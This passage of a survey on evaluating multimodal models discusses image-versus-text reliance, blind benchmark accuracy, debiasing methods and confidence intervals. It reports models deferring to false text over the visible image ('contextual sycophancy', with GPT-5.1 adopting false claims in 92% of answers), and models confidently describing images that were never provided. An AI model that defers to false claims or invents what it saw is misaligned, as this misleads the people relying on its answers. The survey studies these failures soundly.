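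The index is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how strongly a model responds to either input. One version of the Qwen model had audio and image effects of 0.24 and 0.28, compared with 1.64 and 1.68 in the original, yet both models had an index near one half. The index also leaves out the direction of an effect, so random variation between questions keeps it above zero. On the development questions, the repaired model's image effect averaged about 0.07 when direction was counted and 0.34 when it wasn't. The two effects should therefore be reported next to the index.

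### When text contradicts the image

Text supplied with an image can make a model rely less on the image. In the chest X-ray study, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues also gave MedGemma the written report for the original image. Swapping the image changed 4.3% of answers with the report, compared with 20.9% without it. Warning the model that the report might be wrong made almost no difference.

This isn't necessarily a fault, because a radiologist's report is good evidence. The image still had some influence. In the version with the slightly different prompt, 4.7% of answers changed, but the margin between "yes" and "no" moved by more than 0.5 on 32% of trials.

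Ignoring the image is clearly a mistake when the text is false. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) calls this failure contextual sycophancy. The study used 499 artificial images of scenes that defy common sense and 499 ordinary photographs. For each artificial image, Gemini wrote a question and a false sentence that supported the common-sense answer instead of the visible one. The models were given the image, the false sentence and an instruction to prioritize the image.

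Lai and Huang also tried having the model answer in two steps. First, the model describes the image as it relates to the question. Then it answers from that description and the text, without seeing the image again. The last two columns show results for this method with the text available from the start and with the text withheld until the second step.

| Accuracy on strange images | Image only | Image and false text | Two steps, text from the start | Two steps, text withheld at first |
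|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

GPT-5.1's accuracy fell to 7.9%, and it adopted the false claim in 92% of its answers. Its accuracy rose to 84.2% when it described the images before reading the text, so it could evidently extract the right information from most of them. Most of that gain came from answering in two steps, and withholding the text added a further 20.5 points. For Kimi-K2.5, withholding the text lowered accuracy.

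GPT-5.1 is also the only model that did worse with the false text than with the image alone. The other five improved, perhaps because the sentence hinted at what the question was about, or because only the prompt with text told them to prioritize the image. When GPT-4o wrote the false sentences for 100 of the strange images, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0%. Its score therefore depended heavily on who wrote the text, and the 7.9% is better evidence of how badly the model can fail than of how often it does.

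One result casts some doubt on the test itself. Sentences meant to describe the strange scene correctly lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 26.3% to 17.8%. Lai and Huang treat this as interference from the text, but they acknowledge that no person separately checked whether the sentences were true.

### Reward models that judge from the text

The same shortcut can affect reward models, which score possible answers and are used to teach multimodal models which answers people prefer. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models on three collections of images, questions and paired answers. When the test data came from the same collection as the training data, the models chose the preferred answer 91.4% of the time. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average.

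The researchers found a likely reason in one collection, whose creators had made the bad answers by inserting false details into good ones. As a result, the bad answers often contained descriptions unrelated to the question, which a reward model could detect without using the image.

On data from a different collection, accuracy fell to 68.1%. To see how much text shortcuts contributed, Li and colleagues trained a second reward model without images and used it to divide the test examples:

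Shortcut-failure degradation = accuracy where the text-only model is right − accuracy where the text-only model is wrong

The gap is in the accuracy of the model with images. It would be near zero if the model judged independently of the text patterns, but it averaged 39.5 points and ranged from 14.2 to 57.5. Some of it may come from examples that are hard for any model, with or without images. Still, when the researchers tried to counter the shortcut by giving more weight in training to examples that the text-only model got wrong, accuracy on unfamiliar collections rose from 68.1% to 78.5%.

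## Can the benchmark be answered without looking?

Blind accuracy is a model's accuracy when it gets the questions without the images. It depends on the benchmark as well as the model. If models can answer most of a vision test blind, a high score on that test is weak evidence that they can interpret images.

### Facts and patterns

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to answer without looking. A knowledge shortcut relies on facts from pretraining. For example, a model asked for the height of a refrigerator in a video can answer with the usual height of refrigerators. A statistical shortcut relies on patterns in the test's own questions and answers. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos of rooms, have the answer "2". CV-Bench, another vision test, has questions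 about which of two objects is closer. Books are the correct answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and bookcases are correct in none of their 42.

Larger language models know more facts, so their blind scores should rise mainly on tests with knowledge shortcuts. Brown and colleagues found this pattern across three sizes of LLaVA-OneVision. Blind scores rose with size on MMMU, a set of college-level questions from many subjects, but stayed flat on VSI-Bench.

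The distinction isn't always clear. The longest dimension of dishwashers in VSI-Bench averages 90 cm, with a standard deviation of only 3 cm. A model could know this from pretraining or learn it from the test's answers. Pretraining data may also contain the test questions. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reported that some benchmark questions could be answered without the image and that some had leaked into training data. It introduced MMStar, a manually reviewed set of questions meant to require the image.

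### The mirage score

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro on three medical and three general benchmarks with the images and videos removed. The prompts still told the models to answer from the missing material. Models often respond to such prompts by describing a picture that doesn't exist, which the paper calls a mirage. On a separate set of 200 questions about missing images, the models tested did this without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average.

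The mirage score is the share of a model's accuracy that remains:

Mirage score = blind accuracy / accuracy with images

Each model's average score across the six benchmarks was between 70% and 80%. Average scores across the models ranged from 60% to 99% depending on the benchmark, with the medical benchmarks near the top of that range.

These figures include lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 80% with images and 60% without them, on questions with four options. Its mirage score is 75%, but guessing alone would give it 25% accuracy. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract chance from both accuracies:

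**Corrected retention = (blind accuracy − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)**

Here that is (60 − 25) / (80 − 25), or 64%.

The correction matters most for yes-or-no questions, such as those from VQA-RAD in the *Mirage* study. A model that answers every question correctly with images and guesses at random without them would have a mirage score of 50%. If its accuracy with images were 75%, its mirage score would be 67%, even though the text still didn't help it answer.

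Asadi and colleagues published enough counts to correct the scores of three models on two benchmarks. MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, has four options per question in their tests, and MedXpertQA-MM, a medical exam with images, has five.

| | With images | Blind | Mirage score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
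| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

The corrected figures are still high for tests of vision, but most are closer to 50% than to 75%. In the last row, Gemini-3-Pro gained 39.9 points from images, more than it scored without them, which contradicts the claim in *Mirage* that blind accuracy always exceeded the gain from images. Its low blind scores could partly reflect refusals to answer, which get no credit.

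### What the correction changes

Ye and colleagues applied the correction to an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. These results are for multiple-choice questions.

| Benchmark | With images | Blind | Chance | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 85% | 66% |
| BLINK | 49.3% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 83% | 27% |
| MMMU | 50.6% | 41.3% | 26.3% | 82% | 62% |
| MMVP | 66.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 76% | 0% |
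| MMStar | 55.4% | 26.1% | 26.9% | 47% | −3% |

MathVerse and BLINK look equally flawed before the correction. After it, BLINK looks much better, though its 95% interval is wide (9% to 45%). MMStar seems to work as its designers intended, at least for a model of this size.

The corrected ratio becomes unstable when accuracy with images is close to chance. On one set of questions, InternVL3-9B scored 2.6 points above chance with images and 6.3 points below it without them, which gives a ratio of −244%. If accuracy with images is at or below chance, the ratio has no useful meaning. It is therefore better to report both accuracies alongside the ratio.

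Retention also depends on the chance level an evaluator assumes. HallusionBench asks yes-or-no questions, so its chance level is 50% and retention is −26%. If an evaluator treats the questions as free-form, with a chance level of zero, retention is 79%. A chance level of zero can be misleading even for questions without options. Always answering "2" would get more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions right, so the score from always giving the most common answer is a useful second baseline.

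### Telling the model to guess

The wording of the prompt also affects blind accuracy. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the questions from three benchmarks again, but told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 subjects, higher in five and unchanged in two.

They suggest that a model that assumes it has an image uses hidden patterns that it doesn't use when it knowingly guesses. That is possible, but they tested only one model, and the new instruction also asked for reasons and contradicted the earlier instruction to answer from the image. Either change could have affected accuracy. Whatever the cause, benchmark designers who filter questions by asking a model to guess will probably miss some that a model can answer without the image.

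Models may also use what they learned about particular benchmarks in training. Gemini-3-Pro's blind accuracy on two medical tests rose when the prompt named the test, which suggests that the model had learned either the tests' typical patterns or some of their questions.

### Beating radiologists without X-rays

Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only model to exploit a benchmark's patterns. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On ReXVQA's held-out test, the model scored higher than every frontier multimodal model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

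This is a clear case of a statistical shortcut. The original Qwen model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the questions. But the comparison favours the text-only model, because neither the radiologists nor the frontier models had practised on 100,000 questions from the same source. The human comparison is also small. In *ReXVQA* (2025), three radiology residents answered questions on 200 cases, and the best scored 77.3%. The experiment shows that a model can score high on ReXVQA without being able to read X-rays, though not how well the other models read them.

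### Removing the questions that models answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean for comparing a chosen set of models:

1. Give every model the whole benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. As an option, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any available training set, and also remove the questions it gets right.
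4. Test all the models on the remaining questions, with images.

They applied it to three models without the optional step. MicroVQA is a test about microscope images.

| | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 1,730 → 428 | 2,000 → 514 | 1,042 → 240 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 61.5% → 15.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% → 68.2% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 63.5% → 22.1% |
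| Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% → 72.8% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Filtering removes about three quarters of the questions, many of them only because a model guessed correctly. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions (1 − 0.75³). With ten models, this would rise to 94%. Adding models therefore removes more questions even when the text contains no clues.

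The filter also makes the remaining questions unusually hard for these models, much as selecting questions by one model's errors does. Without the image, every model answered every remaining question incorrectly or not at all. If the image doesn't help and a model repeats the answer it gave without it, it will be wrong again. This may explain why GPT-5.1 scores only 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, where guessing among five options would give 20%.

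Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute measures and emphasise that the rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks. But Gemini-3-Pro stayed first on all three, and only second and third place swapped. The new differences are about 5 questions on MMMU-Pro and 10 on MedXpertQA-MM.

### Does a model that can answer blind ignore the image?

A model might guess the answer from the question and still use the image when it has one. Some questions also give the same evidence in both the image and the text. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had people label questions by whether they could be answered from the image alone, the text alone, either one, or only both together. If either one is enough, a correct answer without the image doesn't show which one the model uses when it has both.

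Researchers found the same problem earlier in language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Many models can guess the answer from the second sentence alone. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, selected examples that simple models could solve through patterns in the second sentence, then edited the first sentence, or context, so that the right answer changed. For example, they changed a girl walking an ox through a green field to a girl riding an ox across the Sahara, but kept the second sentence, which said that she was riding it in a desert. A model trained on both sentences got 75% to 90% of the edited examples right in seven of the eight types of edit, and 42% in the other. It had learned to use the context even though its training data contained shortcuts.

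Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems by reinforcement learning, but replaced every diagram with a gray rectangle. When tested with real diagrams, the model was 12.5 points more accurate than before training, about half the gain from training with real diagrams. Most of this improvement appeared only when the model had diagrams at test time; with no image, the gain was 3.2 points.

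Sometimes a multimodal model does not use the image. *NepOOC-M* (2026), a Nepali-English benchmark for spotting captions used out of context, reports nearly identical scores for a text-only model (94.65) and the same language model combined with an image encoder (94.56). Swapping the images or replacing them with black ones changed at most one of the combined model's 228 predictions. The matching scores alone would not have been enough to show that the images went unused, so the swap was needed to test the model with its image input still in place.

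### The Test-set Stress-Test

A blind test measures what a model can already answer from the text, but not what it could learn from the benchmark's patterns. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend that designers train a text-only model on their own test before releasing it. Their Test-set Stress-Test uses cross-validation, so that the model never trains on the question it is answering:

1. Remove the images or videos and keep the questions and answer options.
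2. Split the questions at random into five parts, called folds.
3. Fine-tune a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on four folds with their correct answers.
4. Score the model on the fifth fold.
5. Repeat until each fold has been the test fold once.

Each question x gets a bias score, s(x). For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, it reflects how close the model's answer is to the correct number. The benchmark's score is the average of s(x) over all questions. Subtracting the same model's score before fine-tuning separates what it learned from the test from what it already knew:

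Learned gain = score after cross-validated training − score before training

The last column of this table gives GPT-4o's ordinary blind accuracy on multiple-choice questions. It isn't directly comparable with the other columns, which are based mainly on probabilities.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Learned gain | GPT-4o, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0% |
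| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8% |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not given |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6% |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3% |

GPT-4o answers over half of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing the images, but Qwen improves very little after training on them. This suggests that the answers come from knowledge gained in pretraining, though it doesn't show whether that is general knowledge or memorised test questions. GPT-4o does much worse on VSI-Bench without the video, but a model can learn patterns in the questions.

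An ordinary blind test can miss those patterns. Before training, Qwen scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 on MMStar, both close to chance. Training raised the VSI-Bench score by 13.6 points but the MMStar score by only 5.4.

A model that never trains on a test's answers may still train on other questions made the same way. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to write 10,000 questions about different rooms, then fine-tuned a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on them. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so the model could use most of what raised its score without seeing the videos.

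The learned gain is approximate. On CV-Bench, it varied from about 13 to 18 points when the researchers repeated the procedure. On MMMU, it was +5.4 points when they counted correct answers instead of averaging probabilities, so "almost nothing" depends partly on the scoring. Random folds can also put questions about the same room in both the training and test folds, but keeping each room's questions together lowered the VSI-Bench gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

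A second version of the test replaces the language model with a random forest, a set of decision trees that uses hand-chosen features. This shows which patterns help predict the answers. For questions about object size, nearly all the forest's predictive power came from the average size of each type of object. Designers could, for example, include dishwashers of more varied sizes or drop the dishwasher questions.

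### Pruning a benchmark

Brown and colleagues also describe iterative bias pruning, which uses the bias scores to remove questions:

1. Calculate s(x) for every question.
2. Remove a batch of questions with the highest scores.
3. Train the text-only model again on what remains and recalculate the scores.
4. Stop after removing a set number of questions, or when no score is above a chosen threshold.

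The designers need to recalculate the scores after removing questions because the removal changes the patterns. If they delete many questions with the answer "2", for example, "3" may become the best guess.

Any smaller test can give different results by chance, so Brown and colleagues compared each pruned test with versions that had the same number of questions removed at random. They mainly compared the vision-blind gap, which is accuracy with the videos minus accuracy without them. The table shows the results for the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B.

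| Version of VSI-Bench | Questions | With video | Blind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,130 | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Random removal | 2,362 | not given | not given | 12.4 |
| Automatic pruning within each question type | 2,360–2,362 | not given | not given | 14.1–14.7 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 2,362 | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

VSI-Bench-Debiased, the released version, did best, but the researchers made it with hand-written filters for each question type instead of the pruning algorithm. One filter, for example, removes objects close to the average size for their category. Automatic pruning helped less, and when it removed 1,000 questions without balancing the question types, the gap didn't change.

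The debiased version has 54% fewer questions and a different mix. It keeps 212 of the 217 easy questions about relative direction but only 54 of the 378 medium ones, so its scores aren't comparable with the original's. The benefit also varies by model. The gap grew by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial reasoning, but changed by −0.5 to +2.2 points for the five models with the lowest original blind scores. Those models had probably learned fewer of the patterns that the filters removed.

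Pruning 100 questions from MMMU widened the gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points, which is within the range for random removal (4.6 to 8.8). This fits the finding that MMMU has few learnable patterns, but the evidence is weak because the same model's gap also barely changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased.

There is also no single correct set of questions to remove. The language model and the random forest selected 1,132 questions between them but agreed on only 68. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the stress test on the debiased version, so that version may contain new patterns.

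Another approach is to design questions from the start so that answering them requires the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) introduces a benchmark where removing the image lowers accuracy on the basic questions by 34 to 61 points.

### Video questions without the video

In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave models the questions and answer options from three video benchmarks without the videos or subtitles.

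| Blind accuracy | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 38.6% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 41.0% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3% | 52.7% | 61.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 53.3% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 58.2% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

Gemini-3.1-Pro scored between 58% and 63% on VideoMME, VideoMMMU and MMVU without seeing any video frames. Some of its correct answers were presumably lucky guesses. If it guessed evenly among the options whenever it couldn't answer from the text, it answered about 44% of questions from the text on VideoMME, 57% on VideoMMMU and 54% on MMVU.

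The text of a question can help a model answer without looking in several ways. Asking how a cookie changes after someone decorates it suggests the answer "it becomes more colorful". Common knowledge suggests that a person descending a cliff relies on a rope. If the question is where someone pours cooking oil, a model can rule out the sink and the floor and choose the wok. A model can also guess a typical scene, such as a cat grooming itself, and happen to be right.

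Better reasoning makes it easier to answer without looking, so a filter based on one generation of models becomes outdated. VideoMME had excluded questions that a leading model of the time could answer without the video. Zhang and colleagues found that newer or larger models mostly improved on the text-only part of the score, while the extra accuracy from video often stayed flat or fell. The models didn't necessarily become worse at using video, because a model that already gets 58% right without the video can gain at most 42 percentage points from watching it.

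Training data has the same weakness. GPT-5-mini could answer 31% of the questions in Video-R1-260K, a popular training set of videos and images, from the text alone. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the other 69%, and its average score on the three benchmarks rose from 57.2% to 59.5% with 64 frames per video. A model trained on the full set scored 53.3%. But the full-set scores match those of an existing model, Video-R1, whose developers also prepared data for a supervised warm-up stage, so the choice of questions may not explain the whole difference.

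### Recognising unanswerable questions from their wording

Some benchmarks test whether a model declines to answer when the image doesn't contain the necessary evidence. These tests can also have shortcuts if the unanswerable questions look different from the answerable ones. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) checked for such shortcuts by giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B only the question or only the image, then training a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations, to predict whether the question could be answered from the image.

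| Benchmark | Probe with question only | Probe with image only |
|---|---|---|
| MM-UPD | 90.2% | 54.4% |
| TUBench | 68.7% | 60.9% |
| UNK-VQA | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| VAD-R | 48.2% | 47.6% |

The shortcuts come from how people made the questions. Part of MM-UPD created unanswerable questions by deleting the correct option, and the probe identified them from the text with 99.8% accuracy. TUBench blanked out cells in its questions about tables, and the probe reached 99.7% from the image alone. The probe's 54.0% accuracy on UNK-VQA isn't evidence of a shortcut, because about 54% of the questions are unanswerable and always predicting "unanswerable" would score the same.

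To avoid these clues when building VAD-R, He and Chen generated questions about unedited photographs and used a question-only probe to remove those whose answerability was easy to predict. A second model then checked whether the image lacked the evidence. Of 30,386 candidate questions, 8,357 passed the first filter and 1,852 reached the final benchmark.

This selection partly explains VAD-R's near-chance results, because the filter and the later test used the same kind of probe on the same model. A different probe might find other clues. Some shortcuts also appear only when both inputs are present, as *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) showed in language tasks. The matching numbers that Bleeker and colleagues planted in photographs and captions are an extreme example that a single-input test would miss.

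On VAD-R, eight open models declined to answer only 11.4% of the unanswerable questions on average, and three commercial models declined 16.3%. When He and Chen asked the same models directly whether each question was answerable, the open models correctly identified 78.0% of the unanswerable ones and the commercial models 94.9%. The direct question also made the models more likely to reject answerable questions. The commercial models accepted 98.0% of these in the first test but only 68.4% when asked directly.

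## How far can these measurements be trusted?

A model without a shortcut can appear to have one. Suppose a model recognises 80% of surfboards in every setting and is tested on four groups of 50 pictures. By chance, the lowest of the four scores will be about 74% on average. Wrong labels, edited pictures and misread answers can also create a false gap or hide a real one.

### Error bars for small groups

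The standard error is the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the accuracy the model would have on an unlimited supply of similar pictures. For an accuracy p on n pictures, it is:

Standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model gets 40 of 50 pictures right, its accuracy is 80%, with a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 69% to 91%. This method assumes that the possible results follow a bell curve, an assumption that works poorly for small groups and for accuracies near 0% or 100%. For example, if the model gets all 50 right, the standard error is zero and the interval contains only 100%.

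The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true accuracy that could plausibly have produced the result. With z = 1.96, it is:

Wilson interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 40 correct answers out of 50, it runs from 67% to 89%, and for 50 out of 50, from 93% to 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared methods for computing confidence intervals on simulated tests with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones came close to 95% even on smaller tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the usual interval. Miller and Bowyer et al. agree that it works for tests with thousands of questions, but a test that large can still have groups of only 50.

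Bootstrapping, another common method, draws a new sample of the same size from the test results, allowing repeats, and recalculates the metric. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. This works for almost any metric, but Bowyer and colleagues found that these intervals were also too narrow on small tests.

A spurious gap includes sampling error from both of the groups it compares. With 50 pictures in each group and accuracy near 80%, a gap of up to about 16 points could be due to chance. With 250 pictures in each, that figure falls to about 7 points.

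These calculations assume that all answers are independent. POPE asks six questions about each of 500 pictures, and a blurred picture may cause several mistakes. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 points if all 3,000 answers are independent, but 1.3 points if the model always gets all six questions about a picture right or all six wrong. Clustered standard errors measure where a test falls between these extremes. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. A bootstrap can account for the same grouping by resampling whole pictures with all their questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases.

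### Why the worst group looks too bad

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of several uncertain estimates, so it tends to come from a group whose measured accuracy is below its true accuracy by chance. This table shows the expected worst-group accuracy when the true accuracy is 80% in every group.

| Number of groups | Pictures per group | Expected worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 74% |
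| 4 | 1,000 | 79% |
| 8 | 50 | 72% |
| 8 | 125 | 75% |
| 8 | 1,000 | 78% |

Adding a second cue to a test can lower worst-group accuracy even if the model ignores both cues. This bias is largest when the groups have similar accuracies. It hardly affects a result such as LLaVA's 13% on waterbirds over land, because no other group's accuracy is nearly as low.

Other summaries of group differences have the same problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that six common ones, including the difference between the best and worst groups, all exaggerate how much groups differ. For the variance between groups, they give a simple correction:

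Corrected variance = observed variance − average squared standard error

If a model scores 88%, 82%, 78% and 72% on four groups of 50 pictures each, the standard deviation of those scores is 6.7 points. Correcting for sampling noise reduces it to 3.7 points, so chance could account for much of the apparent difference between the groups.

An ordinary bootstrap makes this problem worse because it adds sampling error to results that already contain some. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with the same true accuracy, so the true variance between groups was zero. The ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for that variance never contained zero, while intervals corrected for both sources of error contained it more than 99% of the time. In simulations where the groups' true accuracies differed, the ordinary intervals contained the true variance 10% to 15% of the time, and the corrected ones 93%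 to 95%.

The correction applies to the variance, not to worst-group accuracy. One way to remove the downward bias in worst-group accuracy is to identify the worst group on half the pictures and measure its accuracy on the other half. The result will be too high if the group chosen from the first half is not the true worst one.

A larger test set is the most reliable solution. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under changed conditions, tripled the test set of its CivilComments dataset to measure worst-group accuracy more precisely. The task is to detect toxic online comments, and the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions. *WILDS* also left out one identity because it had too few examples. For wildlife photographs, *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) similarly averages only over camera locations with at least 50 examples.

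Leaving out a small group makes the minimum less noisy, but readers then don't learn how the model performs on that group. It is more informative to report the group with its wide interval and exclude it only from the summary. Small groups are common when a test combines several attributes. In one medical dataset that *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) examined, almost half of the combined groups had fewer than 25 people.

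### Comparing models on the same pictures

Two models usually have difficulty with many of the same questions. A paired comparison takes the difference between their scores on each question, which removes much of the variation in difficulty. In an invented test of 200 pictures, model A gets 160 right and model B gets 146.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 140 | 20 |
| A wrong | 6 | 34 |

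Model A is 7 points more accurate. If we treat the scores as unrelated, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1 to 15 points, so the models could be equally good. Pairing the scores by picture narrows the interval to between 2 and 12 points, because only the 26 pictures on which the models disagree affect the difference. The same method can compare one model before and after training, or results on a photograph before and after an edit.

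A model's score also varies from one run to the next. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces this variation. Miller advises against removing it by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, because this can also change the accuracy. In one of his examples, a model's average accuracy rises from 67% to 75% only because it always gives its most likely answer at the lower temperature.

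Running the whole analysis on two samples from the same model, as *A Calibrated Instrument* does, is a useful check on the error bars. If the results show a difference between the samples, the error bars are too small.

### Searching through many cues

If a researcher runs 32 independent tests on cues that have no effect, each test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 81%. Reporting the largest gap also exaggerates its size. With 100 pictures on each side and accuracy near 80%, the largest of 32 independent gaps would average about 12 points even if every true gap were zero.

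Medical researchers have the same problem when they search a trial for the patients who benefit most. In simulations, *Comparing Approaches to Treatment Effect Estimation for Subgroups in Clinical Trials* (2016) found that simple estimates exaggerated the benefit for the selected patients, and that the exaggeration grew with the number of characteristics searched. In some simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true effect less than half the time.

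SpurLens keeps the strongest cue for each object, so Hosseini and colleagues checked its perception gaps against random rankings. For each object, they ranked the pictures at random 16 times and kept the largest gap. They repeated this 16 times and averaged the 16 largest gaps. Each cell gives the gap for the strongest proposed cue, then the strongest random ranking, in percentage points.

| Model | COCO | HardImageNet | ImageNet subset |
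|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 15.2 / 8.7 | 5.9 / 5.3 | 6.7 / 5.0 |
| Llama-3.2 | 14.8 / 8.6 | 15.0 / 8.5 | 17.7 / 9.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 16.0 / 8.4 | 13.2 / 7.4 | 15.7 / 8.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.4 / 10.6 | 12.6 / 9.1 | 11.9 / 8.3 |

The proposed cues beat the random rankings in every case, which supports the claim that SpurLens finds real cues. But on COCO, random rankings produce more than half of the reported gap for all four models, and on HardImageNet, Qwen2-VL's gap is barely above the random baseline. The comparison also slightly favors SpurLens, which starts with up to 32 candidates per object, while the baseline uses 16 random rankings. With 32 random rankings, the baseline would be roughly a sixth higher, which would put it above Qwen2-VL's gap on HardImageNet.

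Subtracting the baseline doesn't give the true gap, because chance adds less when one cue is much stronger than the rest. It is better to choose the cue on one half of the pictures and measure its gap on the other half. If no cue has an effect, the second measurement will average zero. The researcher can then swap the halves and average the two results, so every picture contributes. Near-identical pictures, and different edits of the same photograph, need to stay in the same half.

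To test every cue instead of only the strongest, a researcher can use a stricter threshold. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk of a false positive by the number of tests. For 32 cues and an overall risk of 5%, the threshold for each test is about 0.16%.

### Wrong labels and changed rankings

More data reduces sampling error but doesn't correct wrong labels. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) checked the labels behind POPE's questions. Two people examined all 500 COCO photographs and agreed on whether each object was visible, absent or ambiguous. Of the objects that POPE listed as present, 9.3% were absent and 13.8% were ambiguous. Of those it listed as absent, 1.7% were present and 4.3% were ambiguous.

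Many of the mistakes involved similar or related objects. COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. Some labels depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) had already found similar errors in POPE, including a computer monitor labelled as a television.

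Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and compared 17 models by F1, POPE's main score. The last column of this table, calculated from their published counts, gives the hallucination rate for objects that often accompany those in the picture (POPE's adversarial questions) minus the rate for random objects.

| Model | "Yes" answers, original test | F1 rank | Perception accuracy | Adversarial gap, points |
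|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 1 → 10 | 93.5% → 99.0% | 20.1 → 14.3 |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 3 → 1 | 86.3% → 95.3% | 8.1 → 5.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 52.2% | 7 → 16 | 91.2% → 96.1% | 16.0 → 11.3 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 12 → 2 | 83.1% → 93.4% | 6.7 → 3.6 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 14 → 4 | 79.7% → 90.1% | 3.6 → 2.0 |

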